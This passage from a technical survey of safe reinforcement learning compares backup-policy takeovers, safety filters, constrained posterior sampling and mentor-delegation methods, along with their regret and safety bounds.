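Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, treat a takeover as a failure. Their algorithm, SAILR, has a backup policy μ and an estimate Q̄(s, a) of the risk of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a in state s and μ acts from then on. Discounting gives less weight to failures in the distant future. The backup policy takes over when

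Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

that is, when the proposal is riskier than the backup's own action by more than a threshold η. Where the backup policy is no safer than the learner, the learner keeps control.

The learner trains on a surrogate process, which has the same transitions and rewards as the real system as long as the learner's proposals pass the test. A proposal that fails gives a reward of −1 and leads to an absorbing state with no further reward. In the real system, μ steers to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends when the proposal fails. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize reward in the surrogate.

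Rewards in the real system lie between 0 and 1, with discount factor γ. Write V(π) for a policy's total discounted reward, F(π) for its discounted probability of failure, and P(π) for the discounted probability that it would trigger a takeover. If the learned policy π̂ comes within ε of the best value in the surrogate, then *without* the backup policy it satisfies

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2P(π*)/(1 − γ) + ε,

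F(π̂) ≤ Q̄(μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

for any comparator π*. Here Q̄(μ) is the estimated risk of following μ from the start, and σ limits how far Q̄ can understate the risk at each step.

The term with P(π*) resembles the gap J′ − J*. If the best policy often passes through states where the backup would take over, the learner loses reward no matter how long it trains.

The bound on failure is weaker than it looks, because ε is measured in units of reward. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can reach 100, so ε = 1 is only 1% of that maximum, but adding 1 to a bound on a probability makes it useless. A larger penalty helps. For a penalty of c, Wagener and colleagues' more general result replaces ε in the bound on failure with ε/c, and the multiplier of P(π*) becomes c + 1/(1 − γ). Raising c from 1 to 100 therefore reduces ε/c from 1 to 0.01, while the multiplier only rises from 101 to 200.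 This assumes that the learner can still achieve the same ε, which may be harder with a larger penalty.

### When do takeovers become rare?

The guarantee requires that wherever one action triggers a takeover, some other action does not, a condition Wagener and colleagues call "partial". A policy that triggers takeovers could then switch to the permitted actions and receive at least 0 from that point on, instead of −c. The best policies in the surrogate therefore never trigger a takeover, and a policy within ε of the best does so with discounted probability at most ε/c. SAILR's test meets the condition if μ uses only actions available to the learner, because the least risky of those actions can't be riskier than the backup's.

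Stabilized Lazy PSRL's test does not meet this requirement. The learner has no permitted action outside R, so a penalty is inevitable once it leaves. If leaving R earned a reward of 1 and the penalty of 1 came one step later, the learner would still gain 0.1 with γ = 0.9. The designer could instead penalize the move that leaves R, but Gaussian noise would still cause some takeovers.

The condition matters in practice. Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a height range. A simple rule based on the height predicted one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. They think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. Rules based on predictions several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without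 the backup.

The penalty also has to suit the sign of the rewards. SAILR's rewards are never negative, so the learner never gains by ending an episode early. In the grid, every move has a cost. With a penalty of 1, the route through M would cost only 2.0 on average, so the robot would run into M to end the episode. The bottom route becomes the best choice only when the penalty exceeds about 5.4. Quadratic costs create the same problem, and with them the cost of continuing has no upper limit.

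### Penalties without ending the episode

A milder option is to let the episode continue and subtract a penalty for each takeover. In the grid, a penalty of c makes the top route's return −(4 + 0.9c), so the learner relies on the fallback if c is below about 2.2 and avoids it if c is higher. The designer can therefore choose c to set how much reliance is acceptable.

Such penalties also help with action aliasing, which can flatten a learner's critic (its estimated value function), leaving no slope to follow. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the designer places the safeguard in the environment or in the policy. Aliasing causes trouble only during learning. If 1 is the largest safe action, subtracting w(u − 1)² from the reward for a proposal u above 1 restores a slope toward the safe actions. Aliasing can affect an inaccurate critic less, because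 the critic's errors may leave some slope.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cart to balance a pole while a filter made the smallest correction needed for safety. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns of 8 to 32 against about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single action, and the critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. A penalty with weight 0.3 rescued all four runs, while a weight of 1 rescued one of them only partly.

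Storing the executed action and training the critic on it did not solve the problem, as one run in ten still stalled even with the penalty. The critic is used to evaluate the policy's proposals, but its training data don't include the proposals that the filter changes.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of changing and recording actions on a pendulum and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. The safeguard either replaced an unsafe proposal with a random safe action or projected it to the closest safe one. (They also tested masking, which offers the learner only safe actions.) Averaged over the algorithms, the quadrotor results were:

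| What the learner stores | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Good | Much worse than with replacement |
| Proposal, with a penalty for unsafe ones | Best reward, fewest takeovers | Best reward, fewest takeovers |
| Executed action | Worse than storing the proposal | Better than storing the proposal |
| Executed action and penalized proposal | Worse than storing the proposal | Better than storing the proposal |

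Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes an action more than projection does, so the policy is less likely to have chosen the executed action itself. This is a particular problem for proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assumes that its data come from the current policy. They recommend storing executed actions only if the algorithm can learn from another controller's data.

With the penalty, the safeguarded learners earned more reward than the average learner without a safeguard. But in both tasks the goal is to hold a system at a safe resting point, so a penalty for unsafe proposals also steers the learner toward its goal. In the grid, where the penalty and the task conflict, a large enough penalty adds two moves to every trip.

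### Keeping the fallback on

Relying on the fallback does little harm if the same fallback will always be there and the learner's reward reflects the fallback's actions. Several recent systems depend on these conditions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that robots playing a competitive game learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's effect on its progress. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also evaluates policies with the filter on, but the training methods it studies include penalizing corrections.

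*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a controller that benefits from relying on a safety shield. The controller learns both an action and how long to wait before choosing the next one. With the shield, it could wait longer and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode. But on a pendulum with a fixed waiting time, the shield took over on 80.6% of steps, and the result amounted to a standard linear-quadratic controller acting at the shortest interval. A system can therefore score well overall even when its learned policy contributes very little, so designers should report the takeover rate alongside the score.

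### Taking the fallback away

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured the effect of using the filter only in training. They trained a simulated agent to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, using the filter, a reward term that penalizes unsafe proposals, both, or neither. They then tested each policy in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
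|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained with no protection. It had never experienced a collision, and its reward did not indicate that its proposed actions were unsafe.

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the filter raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The difference was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion: 91.7% succeeded with both the penalty and the filter, against 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter helped mainly during training, by preventing collisions and speeding up learning. They also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot,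 which then climbed stairs 0.3 metres high without a filter.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), an earlier study of 880 agents in 88 configurations, supports the same conclusion. Some agents became dependent on the takeover system, and penalizing takeovers was among the most effective ways to train safe agents. Well-designed rewards generally mattered more than safe exploration.

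Even a policy that rarely needs its filter may sometimes be unsafe without it. On the quadrotor tasks, Kushwaha and Biron's penalized policies did not violate the filter's constraints under normal conditions. With the filter off, the average share of unsafe episodes was at most 2.1% on any task, and the worst policy reached 4.0%.

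## Can a nonlinear learner with a backup policy still reach the optimum?

A fixed safe region usually leaves a shortfall J′ − J* that adds to regret at every step. Learners of linear systems avoid this with a threshold that grows over time. For nonlinear systems, researchers have tried to remove the shortfall by designing the filter to replace only unsafe actions, or by letting takeovers become rarer as a learned model improves.

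### A filter that leaves every safe action alone

Oh studies systems in which some states count as failures and a policy must avoid them forever with probability 1. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some policy can do this. An action is safe if every possible next state also lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ then meets two conditions at every state x in Ω*:

- φ(x, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a.
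- φ(x, a) = a if a is already safe.

The second condition makes the filter as permissive as possible. In the filtered process, the next state follows p(dy | x, φ(x, a), Θ) and the reward is r(x, φ(x, a)). The construction is the same as for p′ and ℓ′, except that the filter depends on the proposed action as well as the state.

The theorem covers discounted problems with bounded rewards. An algorithm that converges on all such problems also converges in the filtered process, as long as its other conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there. Every path stays in Ω* during training, whichever algorithm proposes the actions. If a policy is within ε of the best in the filtered process, then running it through the filter gives a policy within ε of the best safe policy.

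The last claim follows from the Bellman equation for the filtered process,

V(x) = max over a of { r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ · E[V(y)] },

where y is the next state after φ(x, a). As a runs through all actions, φ(x, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because each safe action maps to itself and no unsafe action gets through. The maximum over proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, which gives the equation for the best safe policy. Because of the discounting, this equation has only one bounded solution, so the two optimal values agree.

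This argument also works for an imperfect filter that always returns a safe action and never changes the actions of at least one best safe policy. A fixed region often fails this test. Suppose the noise in the running example never exceeds 1 in absolute value, θ is 0.5 and the state must stay within ±3. Under the optimal gain of 0.27, the state never goes beyond about ±1.3, so a perfect filter never intervenes and J′ equals J*. A fixed region of ±1 with the fallback u = −x would still replace the optimal action whenever |x| exceeded 1, adding 1.15x² to the cost each time.

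The theorem compares the filtered learner with the best safe policy. If M and T count as failures in the grid from the previous section, the best safe route goes around the bottom and takes 6 moves, while the shortest route takes 2. By the theorem, the filter adds no moves to those 6. The 4 moves beyond the shortest route come from the safety requirement, and no safe policy can avoid them. With Gaussian noise and a bounded set of acceptable states, no policy is safe with probability 1, so Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply.

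Oh describes the learner as unaware of the filter, but the learner still has to train with the filter on. The convergence argument also assumes that the learner learns from the actions it proposed and the rewards that followed. In the grid, the Q-learner that stored only executed actions did not meet this condition.

The experiments used a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target among four pillars. In the Circle task, it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square wall. The observations have 72 and 40 dimensions, too many to compute Ω* exactly, so Oh trained a fallback policy and built two approximate filters around it:

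- The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the situation is safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and permits the action only if the car reaches a known safe state, such as a standstill.

The car had no violations with the rollout-based filter in five runs of each task, at 100,000 steps per run for Goal and 150,000 for Circle. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either baseline. The baselines were a standard learner whose episodes end at a violation and constrained policy optimization, which limits only the expected cost. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the baselines' returns. On Circle, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return.

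These results show that filtering did not hold the learner back relative to other methods. They can't show that the learner reached the best safe return, because nobody knows what that is on these tasks. The fallback also took 2 million simulator steps to train, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies, and the violation counts do not include those steps.

### Fewer takeovers as the model improves

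A perfect filter requires someone to know Ω* in advance. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the learner find out which actions are safe during the run. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious fallback policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Each step has a task reward and a separate safety cost, such as the energy of a collision. The aim is to maximize the expected discounted reward while keeping the expected discounted safety cost within a budget d.

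The next state is f(x, a) plus Gaussian noise, where f is unknown. After each episode k, the learner fits a model with a mean prediction μ_k(x, a) and an uncertainty s_k(x, a). It uses the model to compute Q_k(x, a), a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost of taking action a once and following the fallback from then on. If C_t is the discounted safety cost so far in the episode, the learner's action goes ahead only when

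C_t + γ^t · Q_k(x_t, a_t) < d.

Otherwise the fallback acts. For the estimate to be pessimistic, one would ideally search for the worst system that is consistent with the data, but this is intractable. SOOPER instead simulates the mean model and adds λ · s_k(x, a) to the cost of each step, with

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ.

Here C̄ is a bound on the costs and the kernel, n is the number of state variables, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and β is the width of the confidence intervals in units of s_k. With γ = 0.99, C̄ = 1, n = 4, β = 3 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 8,900. The uncertainty would then have to average about one millionth or less per step for the total penalty to stay below 1. When Wendl and colleagues varied the weight λ on a cart-pole task, higher values made the learner meet the constraint more reliably but reduced its reward.

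Between episodes, SOOPER trains the learner in the learner's own model, where it can try unsafe actions. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback would take over, and the learner then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from that state. SAILR also ends the episode at a takeover, but it gives a fixed penalty instead. With SOOPER, the learner therefore avoids a takeover only when it can safely earn more than the fallback would. Since the trigger depends on C_t and t as well as the state, the planning process is Markov only if both are added to the state, just as the timer must be added for a fallback with a dwell time.

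The planner also adds a bonus for uncertainty,

(γ^t · λ_explore + γ^(t/2) · λ_expand) · s_k(x_t, a_t).

The first part rewards the learner for exploring where it might find more reward. The second rewards it for collecting data that make Q_k less pessimistic, so that more actions pass the test in later episodes. Earlier methods often ran a separate phase of pure exploration for this purpose, during which the reward could be arbitrarily low.

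**Assumptions.** The theorems need the following:

- The functions f, r, c and s_k change at a limited rate, with known limits.
- The function f has norm at most B in the space of functions defined by a bounded kernel.
- The fallback keeps the expected safety cost within d for every f that is plausible at the start, and from every state it costs no more than the best constrained policy.
- The best constrained policy stays strictly below d.

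Like Flynn and colleagues' prior, the second assumption excludes systems whose state can grow without bound, such as the running example. If the kernel never exceeds k_max, then |f(x, a)| is at most B√k_max for each state variable, however large x is. SOOPER's fallback therefore protects against harmful events such as collisions, not against unbounded growth of the state.

### Where SOOPER's proofs fall short

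According to the safety theorem, the expected safety cost stays within d in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof is by induction. If the learner's last action passed the test, switching to the fallback now should keep the total below d. But the test averaged over possible next states, while the fallback starts from the state that actually occurred, where the remaining cost may be higher than the average.

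The following example is an inference from the published rule. Suppose the learner knows the system exactly, the budget is 1 and the fallback never incurs a cost. A car can squeeze past a tire, with a 10% chance of a collision that costs 9. The expected cost of an attempt is 0.9, so it passes the test. If the car gets through, its accumulated cost is still 0, and the next attempt passes too. Ignoring discounting, ten such attempts have an expected total cost of

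9 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 5.9,

almost six times the budget. The rule carries good luck forward as unused budget, but it can't take back the cost of bad luck.

One could repair the rule by charging each of the learner's actions its expected extra cost over the fallback, whatever happens afterwards. The first attempt would then use 0.9 of the budget, and the rule would block a second. The expected total cost equals the fallback's cost from the start plus the expected sum of these charges, so it stays within d if the fallback's cost plus the charges stays within d on every path. When the model is uncertain, the charges must also be pessimistic.

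**The regret bound.** Over N episodes, Wendl and colleagues state that the total reward lost against the best constrained policy is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much about N log N well-chosen observations could reduce the uncertainty about f. The exponent comes from the confidence width β, which grows like √Γ. The bound contains β⁶, or Γ³, and the sum of the model's uncertainties adds a factor of √(ΓN).

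How fast Γ grows depends on the kernel. For the common squared-exponential kernel on a bounded region, Γ grows like (log N)^(D+1), where D is the total number of state variables and actions. A cart-pole has D = 5, so Γ^(7/2) grows like (log N)²¹, which exceeds 10¹⁷ at N = 1,000. For rougher kernels, Γ can grow faster than N^(1/7), and the bound then does not guarantee that the average loss per episode shrinks.

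The proof splits each episode's regret into the learner's regret in the planning process and the reward that the best constrained policy would lose if it ran under the same trigger rule. The second part corresponds to J′ − J*. According to the proof, it shrinks as the model's uncertainty falls, because a safe policy triggers fewer takeovers as Q_k becomes less pessimistic.

Noise can keep the loss per episode from shrinking to zero. Suppose the car needs only one risky pass to reach a much better route, so the best constrained policy takes that risk. In the 10% of episodes with a collision, the accumulated cost of 9 exceeds the budget, and the fallback drives for the rest of the episode. The best policy would have continued to the better route. The learner incurs this loss even with a perfect model, so the average loss per episode stays constant and regret can grow in proportion to the number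 of episodes, N.

The proof also bounds the uncertainty about an untried action by a multiple of the uncertainty along the fallback's path. This can't hold in general. When both θ and b were unknown in the running example, data from the fallback u = −x revealed only θ − b, so the learner could become certain about the fallback's path and still not know what any other action does. It may be able to learn by starting with actions close to the fallback's and gradually moving further away, but it can reach the best policy this way only if a chain of permitted actions leads there.

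If the fallback is less safe than the best policy from at least one state, Wendl and colleagues expect SOOPER to converge only to the best policy that it can reach safely from the fallback.

A smaller mismatch is that the planning process assumes that once the fallback takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends, but the printed rule lets the learner resume as soon as a proposal passes. Keeping the fallback on for the rest of the episode would remove the mismatch.

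### How SOOPER performed

The experiments are more encouraging than these gaps might suggest. Wendl and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks as the model and measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. They trained fallbacks for five simulated tasks under the wrong dynamics, then let SOOPER continue learning under the correct ones. Across five runs per task, SOOPER kept the average cost within budget throughout training on every task. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within budget. The comparison included SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems. Each cost figure is an average over 128 trajectories, which suits a constraint on expected cost but can hide individual collisions.

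Several further tests changed one part of the setup:

- **No early endings.** On cart-pole and race-car tasks, a version that did not end practice runs at a takeover went on incurring high costs. With the endings, takeovers became rarer over training.
- **Starting from scratch.** When the target in a navigation task shrank from a radius of 0.3 to 0.15, learners that started without the pretrained policy failed to converge within 200 episodes, even if they had it as a fallback. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore comes from where the learner starts.
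- **Another kind of noise.** Random errors of up to 0.25 on actions between −1 and 1 did not push the cost over the budget, although the theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the state.
- **Camera images.** SOOPER also came close to the best performance on a cart-pole task in which it saw only 64 × 64 grayscale images.

In the hardware test, a small remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tires, with 60 control decisions per second. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. It also improved on a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving.

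On these tasks, the learner improved a great deal on its fallback despite the takeovers. When noise affects the safety cost, no one has proved that the learner would reach the best constrained policy in the long run.

### Constraints without a takeover

A learner can also respect a safety budget without a fallback. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, adapt PSRL to problems with finitely many states and actions and episodes of H steps. The expected safety cost of an episode should be at most τ. They assume that every system in the prior's support has some policy with an expected cost of at most c_0, a known number below τ, but they do not assume that a safe policy is known.

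In each episode k, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a model from the posterior.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected total of r − (λ_k/η_k) · c in that model, where η_k = (τ − c_0)H√k.
3. Raise λ_k if the policy's expected cost in the drawn model exceeds τ − ε_k, and lower it if the cost is below that, but never to less than zero.
4. Run the policy for the whole episode and update the posterior.

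The weight on safety therefore rises until the learner satisfies a limit slightly stricter than the real one, by a margin ε_k that shrinks roughly like 1/√k. Every episode has the same length, so Osband and Van Roy's objection to Lazy PSRL does not apply.

For S states and A actions, the Bayes regret over K episodes is at most of order

H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / (τ − c_0),

up to logarithms, against the best policy that meets the constraint in the true system. The expected total violation stays below a constant however large K is. Since no fallback ever replaces the learner's action, there is no counterpart to J′ − J* in this bound.

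The violation bound is much weaker than a guarantee for each episode. It limits the sum of each episode's expected cost minus τ, so cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones. In the first episode λ is zero, so safety has no effect on the learner's choice of policy. The bound's constant can also be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10 and τ − c_0 = 1, the printed ε_k exceeds the available slack of 1 for about the first five million episodes. Kalagarla and colleagues report that posterior sampling did better in simulations than two optimistic algorithms that need a known safe policy. However, one of those algorithms, DOPE, guarantees that with high probability no violations occur, and posterior sampling has no such guarantee here.

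Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sample many models at once and check the whole policy before each episode starts. They draw M models from a Gaussian-process prior at the beginning. As data arrive, they clip each model to the current confidence intervals. The learner then picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two constraints:

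- In every one of the M models, the expected safety cost is at most d − Δ.
- The total uncertainty along the predicted path is at least a set amount, so the episode will be informative.

If the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough, the informativeness constraint changes nothing. When no policy can meet both this constraint and the safety constraint, the learner has little left to learn from the safe policies, so it stops exploring and keeps the best of them.

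With enough samples, there is a high probability that at least one model is within ζ of the true system everywhere. The margin Δ = ζ√n · T² · C_max/σ, for episodes of T steps with costs of at most C_max, accounts for the remaining error. So with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode's expected cost stays within d. This check avoids the problem in the tire example because it is done in advance and includes all ten attempts, which gives an expected cost of 5.9.

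It formally needs an impractical number of samples. With four state variables, a norm bound of 3 and δ = 5%, the formula gives at least 200 million models, even before accounting for how small ζ has to be. Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case bound and found that far fewer were enough in practice.

Their optimality theorem guarantees that, after on the order of Γ³/ε² episodes, the final policy is within ε of the best policy the learner can reach from an initially safe one through a continuous path of policies that all stay below the budget by some margin. If a car starts with a safe route to the left of an obstacle, and every route between that one and a better route on the right hits the obstacle, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the better route. The theorem also covers only the final policy, not the reward lost during learning.

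In pendulum and cart-pole simulations, the learner satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best performance. A version that checked only the mean model violated the constraint on both tasks. On a race car like the one in SOOPER's test, a neural-network version improved on its initial policy in three runs without exceeding the safety budget.

All these methods rely on restarting each episode from an acceptable state, and both race-car teams list learning without such restarts as an open problem. The table gives the guarantees as published, but the gaps under noise affect both the regret and safety entries for Wendl and colleagues.

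| Work | Trigger | Modified process | Comparator | Regret | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | Proposed action could lead out of Ω* | Filter changes transitions and rewards | Best policy that is safe with probability 1 | No rate; the shortfall vanishes as training converges | No failures, with probability 1 |
| Wendl and colleagues | Cost so far plus pessimistic future cost reaches d | Practice run ends with the fallback's estimated reward | Best policy with expected cost below d | Γ^(7/2)√N over N episodes | Expected cost within d in every episode, with high probability |
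| Kalagarla and colleagues | None | Reward minus a weighted safety cost | Best policy with expected cost at most τ | √K Bayes regret, up to logarithms | Expected total violation below a constant |
| Vignola and colleagues | None; the learner checks each policy in advance | M sampled models, all subject to the constraint | Best policy reachable through safe ones, with a margin | No cumulative bound; final policy within ε | Expected cost within d in every episode, with high probability |

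## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

All the fallbacks so far assume that the system can recover from a mistake. The controller u = −x works because it can return the state to the safe region from anywhere, and the race cars in the previous section started each episode from an acceptable position. Osband and Van Roy give a small example of a system in which nothing can reverse a wrong choice.

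### Two doors

The learner starts in a hallway with two doors and must open one of them. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it receives 0 forever. It knows all of this except which door is which, and both arrangements are equally likely.

Suppose the learner opens door 1 with probability q. It has no data yet, so q can't depend on which door is the good one. A wrong choice loses 1 at each of T steps, which makes the expected regret

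½ · (1 − q)T + ½ · qT = T/2.

The expected regret is the same for every q, so no algorithm can do better. Over 10,000 steps it is 5,000. Better odds reduce the regret, but it still grows linearly with T. If the learner is 99% sure of the right door, its expected regret is still 0.01T.

The regret theorems for p′ do not apply to this system because they assume that the best average cost J(Θ) is the same from every starting state. Here the best average reward is 1 from the hallway and 0 from behind the wrong door. The theorems would still not apply if the fault in the Lazy PSRL proof were fixed.

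Some definitions of regret also leave out this loss. One compares the learner with the best policy given only the prior. That policy has to guess too, so a learner that guesses has zero regret. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticize another definition, which compares the learner with a better policy only from the states the learner has reached. Under that definition, a learner behind the wrong door counts as successful because no policy could do better from there.

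### Why a fallback does not help

Suppose the safe region contains only the hallway. The fallback takes over once the learner opens the wrong door, but every action behind that door leads to the same state and the same reward. The overridden kernel p′ is therefore identical to p, and the expected regret is still T/2.

A fallback that acts in the hallway applies one fixed rule to every system in the prior, so it opens the same door in both arrangements and is wrong in one of them. A look-ahead filter also fails because neither door is safe in both arrangements, and a certified region could not include the hallway. To choose correctly, the designer would have to know which door is good, and could then tell the learner directly.

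An advisor who knows the right door would help. The advisor acts differently in different systems, so the learner can find out about the system by watching the advisor, which it could not do by watching the fallback.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyses a learner with an advisor of this kind. At each step, the learner either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the advisor chooses the action and the learner sees the choice. The setting has finitely many states and actions, and N hypotheses, each specifying both how the system behaves and how the advisor would act in it.

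The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε.

An advisor who sometimes takes an avoidable risk of permanent damage fails the condition on long-run value, however small the risk. The condition on optimal actions is much milder. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier setting required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

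The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling:

1. Every k steps, draw a hypothesis from the current beliefs and adopt a policy that is optimal for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis.
3. If so, take the action. If not, delegate.
4. Update the beliefs and discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.

With two doors, the learner might sample the hypothesis that door 1 is good. Under the other hypothesis, the advisor would never open door 1, so the learner delegates the choice to the advisor. The advisor opens the right door, and regret is zero after one delegation.

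Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the learner take small risks. Otherwise, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could keep it delegating. However, the learner has a probability of up to η(N − 1) of discarding the true hypothesis, after which it may enter a trap.

Kosoy measures regret with a discount factor γ and scales it to lie between 0 and 1, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. The comparator is the best policy for the true system. With A actions, the regret averaged over the hypotheses is at most a constant C times

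ηN + b/k + √((1 − γ)k · ln N/η) + (1 − γ)k · (ln N/η²) · (1/ε + A).

The terms have these sources:

- **ηN** covers the runs in which the learner discards the true hypothesis.
- **b/k** is the cost of changing policy every k steps. The number b limits how much a recoverable mistake can cost.
- **The square root** is the cost of following policies drawn from wrong hypotheses while the learner finds out which is right.
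- **The last term** is the cost of delegating to an advisor who may act far from optimally.

The number of delegations is limited because the learner gains information from each one. It delegates a proposed action only when hypotheses under which the advisor would never take that action have a total probability of at least η. Under the drawn hypothesis, which also has probability at least η, the advisor takes the action with probability above ε. The advisor's choice therefore provides information of order ηε on average. The learner starts with only ln N to learn, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε), if ε is small compared with 1/A.

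With the best η and k, and γ close enough to 1, the regret under every hypothesis is at most

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (b + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Without the scaling, the regret is of order H^(3/4) for a horizon of H steps, which is worse than √H but still sublinear. It is measured against the true optimum, so there is no shortfall like J′ − J*. With high probability, the number of delegations grows only like H^(1/4).

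The bound depends heavily on N. With N = 10, ε = 0.1, two actions and b = C = 1, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only for horizons longer than about 55 million steps. Doubling N raises that threshold to 4.6 billion. If each of 20 states has two actions and either could be the trap, there are about a million hypotheses, and N⁶ alone is about 10³⁶. The learner must also know the horizon in advance to set η and k.

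Delegating to the advisor at every step would not give the same guarantee. If all actions are safe, an advisor that picks them at random meets both conditions, but its scaled regret doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of distance between states, which allows infinitely many states. Their learner predicts what a mentor would do and acts on the prediction only if the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby state. Otherwise it asks the mentor, and it also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

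This requires advice to carry over between similar states. If the learner takes an action that the mentor chose in a different state, the distribution of the next state can differ from what the mentor's own choice would give by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two states. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

Regret compares separate runs of the learner and the mentor from the same start, so a wrong door counts in full. One wrong step can cost up to T, so the expected total damage from wrong steps has to shrink as T grows. For states with n dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

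T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms. With n = 4 this is T^0.9, or about 250,000 questions in a million steps if the constants are 1. The learner is also only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance, which may be well below the optimum.

### Yielding when the predicted value is low

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the restriction to a known class of systems. The agent's prior includes every environment that a computer program can simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes environments in which the reward can fall to −L, for some large L.

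Suppose L = 999 and the agent expects about 0.9 per step from its usual behavior. A new scheme would yield 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance of leading to −999 per step forever. Its expected value is about 0 per step, so the agent prefers what it already does. If the chance were 0.2%, the expected value would be about −1.

A mentor takes over in two situations:

- **Safety.** The best plan available has a predicted value of −1 or less.
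- **Exploration.** At step t, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for about ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

At all other times, the agent follows the plan with the highest predicted value. Like the Q-learner that ignores overrides, it calculates this value as if no mentor would ever take over.

**Regret.** Define the shortfall at step t as the amount by which the best mentor, taking over from the agent's current history, would do better than the agent. Values are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the agent chooses each mentor with probability at least p when it explores, and the true environment has prior weight w, the expected sum of squared shortfalls over T steps is at most the sum of these terms:

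| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| T^(2/3) · ln T / (4(1 − γ)) | Steps on which a mentor is exploring |
| 12(L + 1)² · T^(1/3) / (1 − γ)² | Later exploration interrupts the agent's plan |
| 8L(L + 1)² · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ)³ | Safety takeovers interrupt the agent's plan |
| 4(L + 2)² · T^(2/3) · ln(1/w) / p² | The agent mispredicts its own results or a mentor's |
| 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3) | Exploration ends before a mentor's later rewards arrive |

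The sum of the squared shortfalls is of order T^(2/3) · log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the shortfalls is then at most of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic factors. The constants are so large that, with one mentor, L = 999, γ = 0.9 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound on the squared shortfalls falls below its trivial limit of T only after about 2 × 10²⁸ steps.

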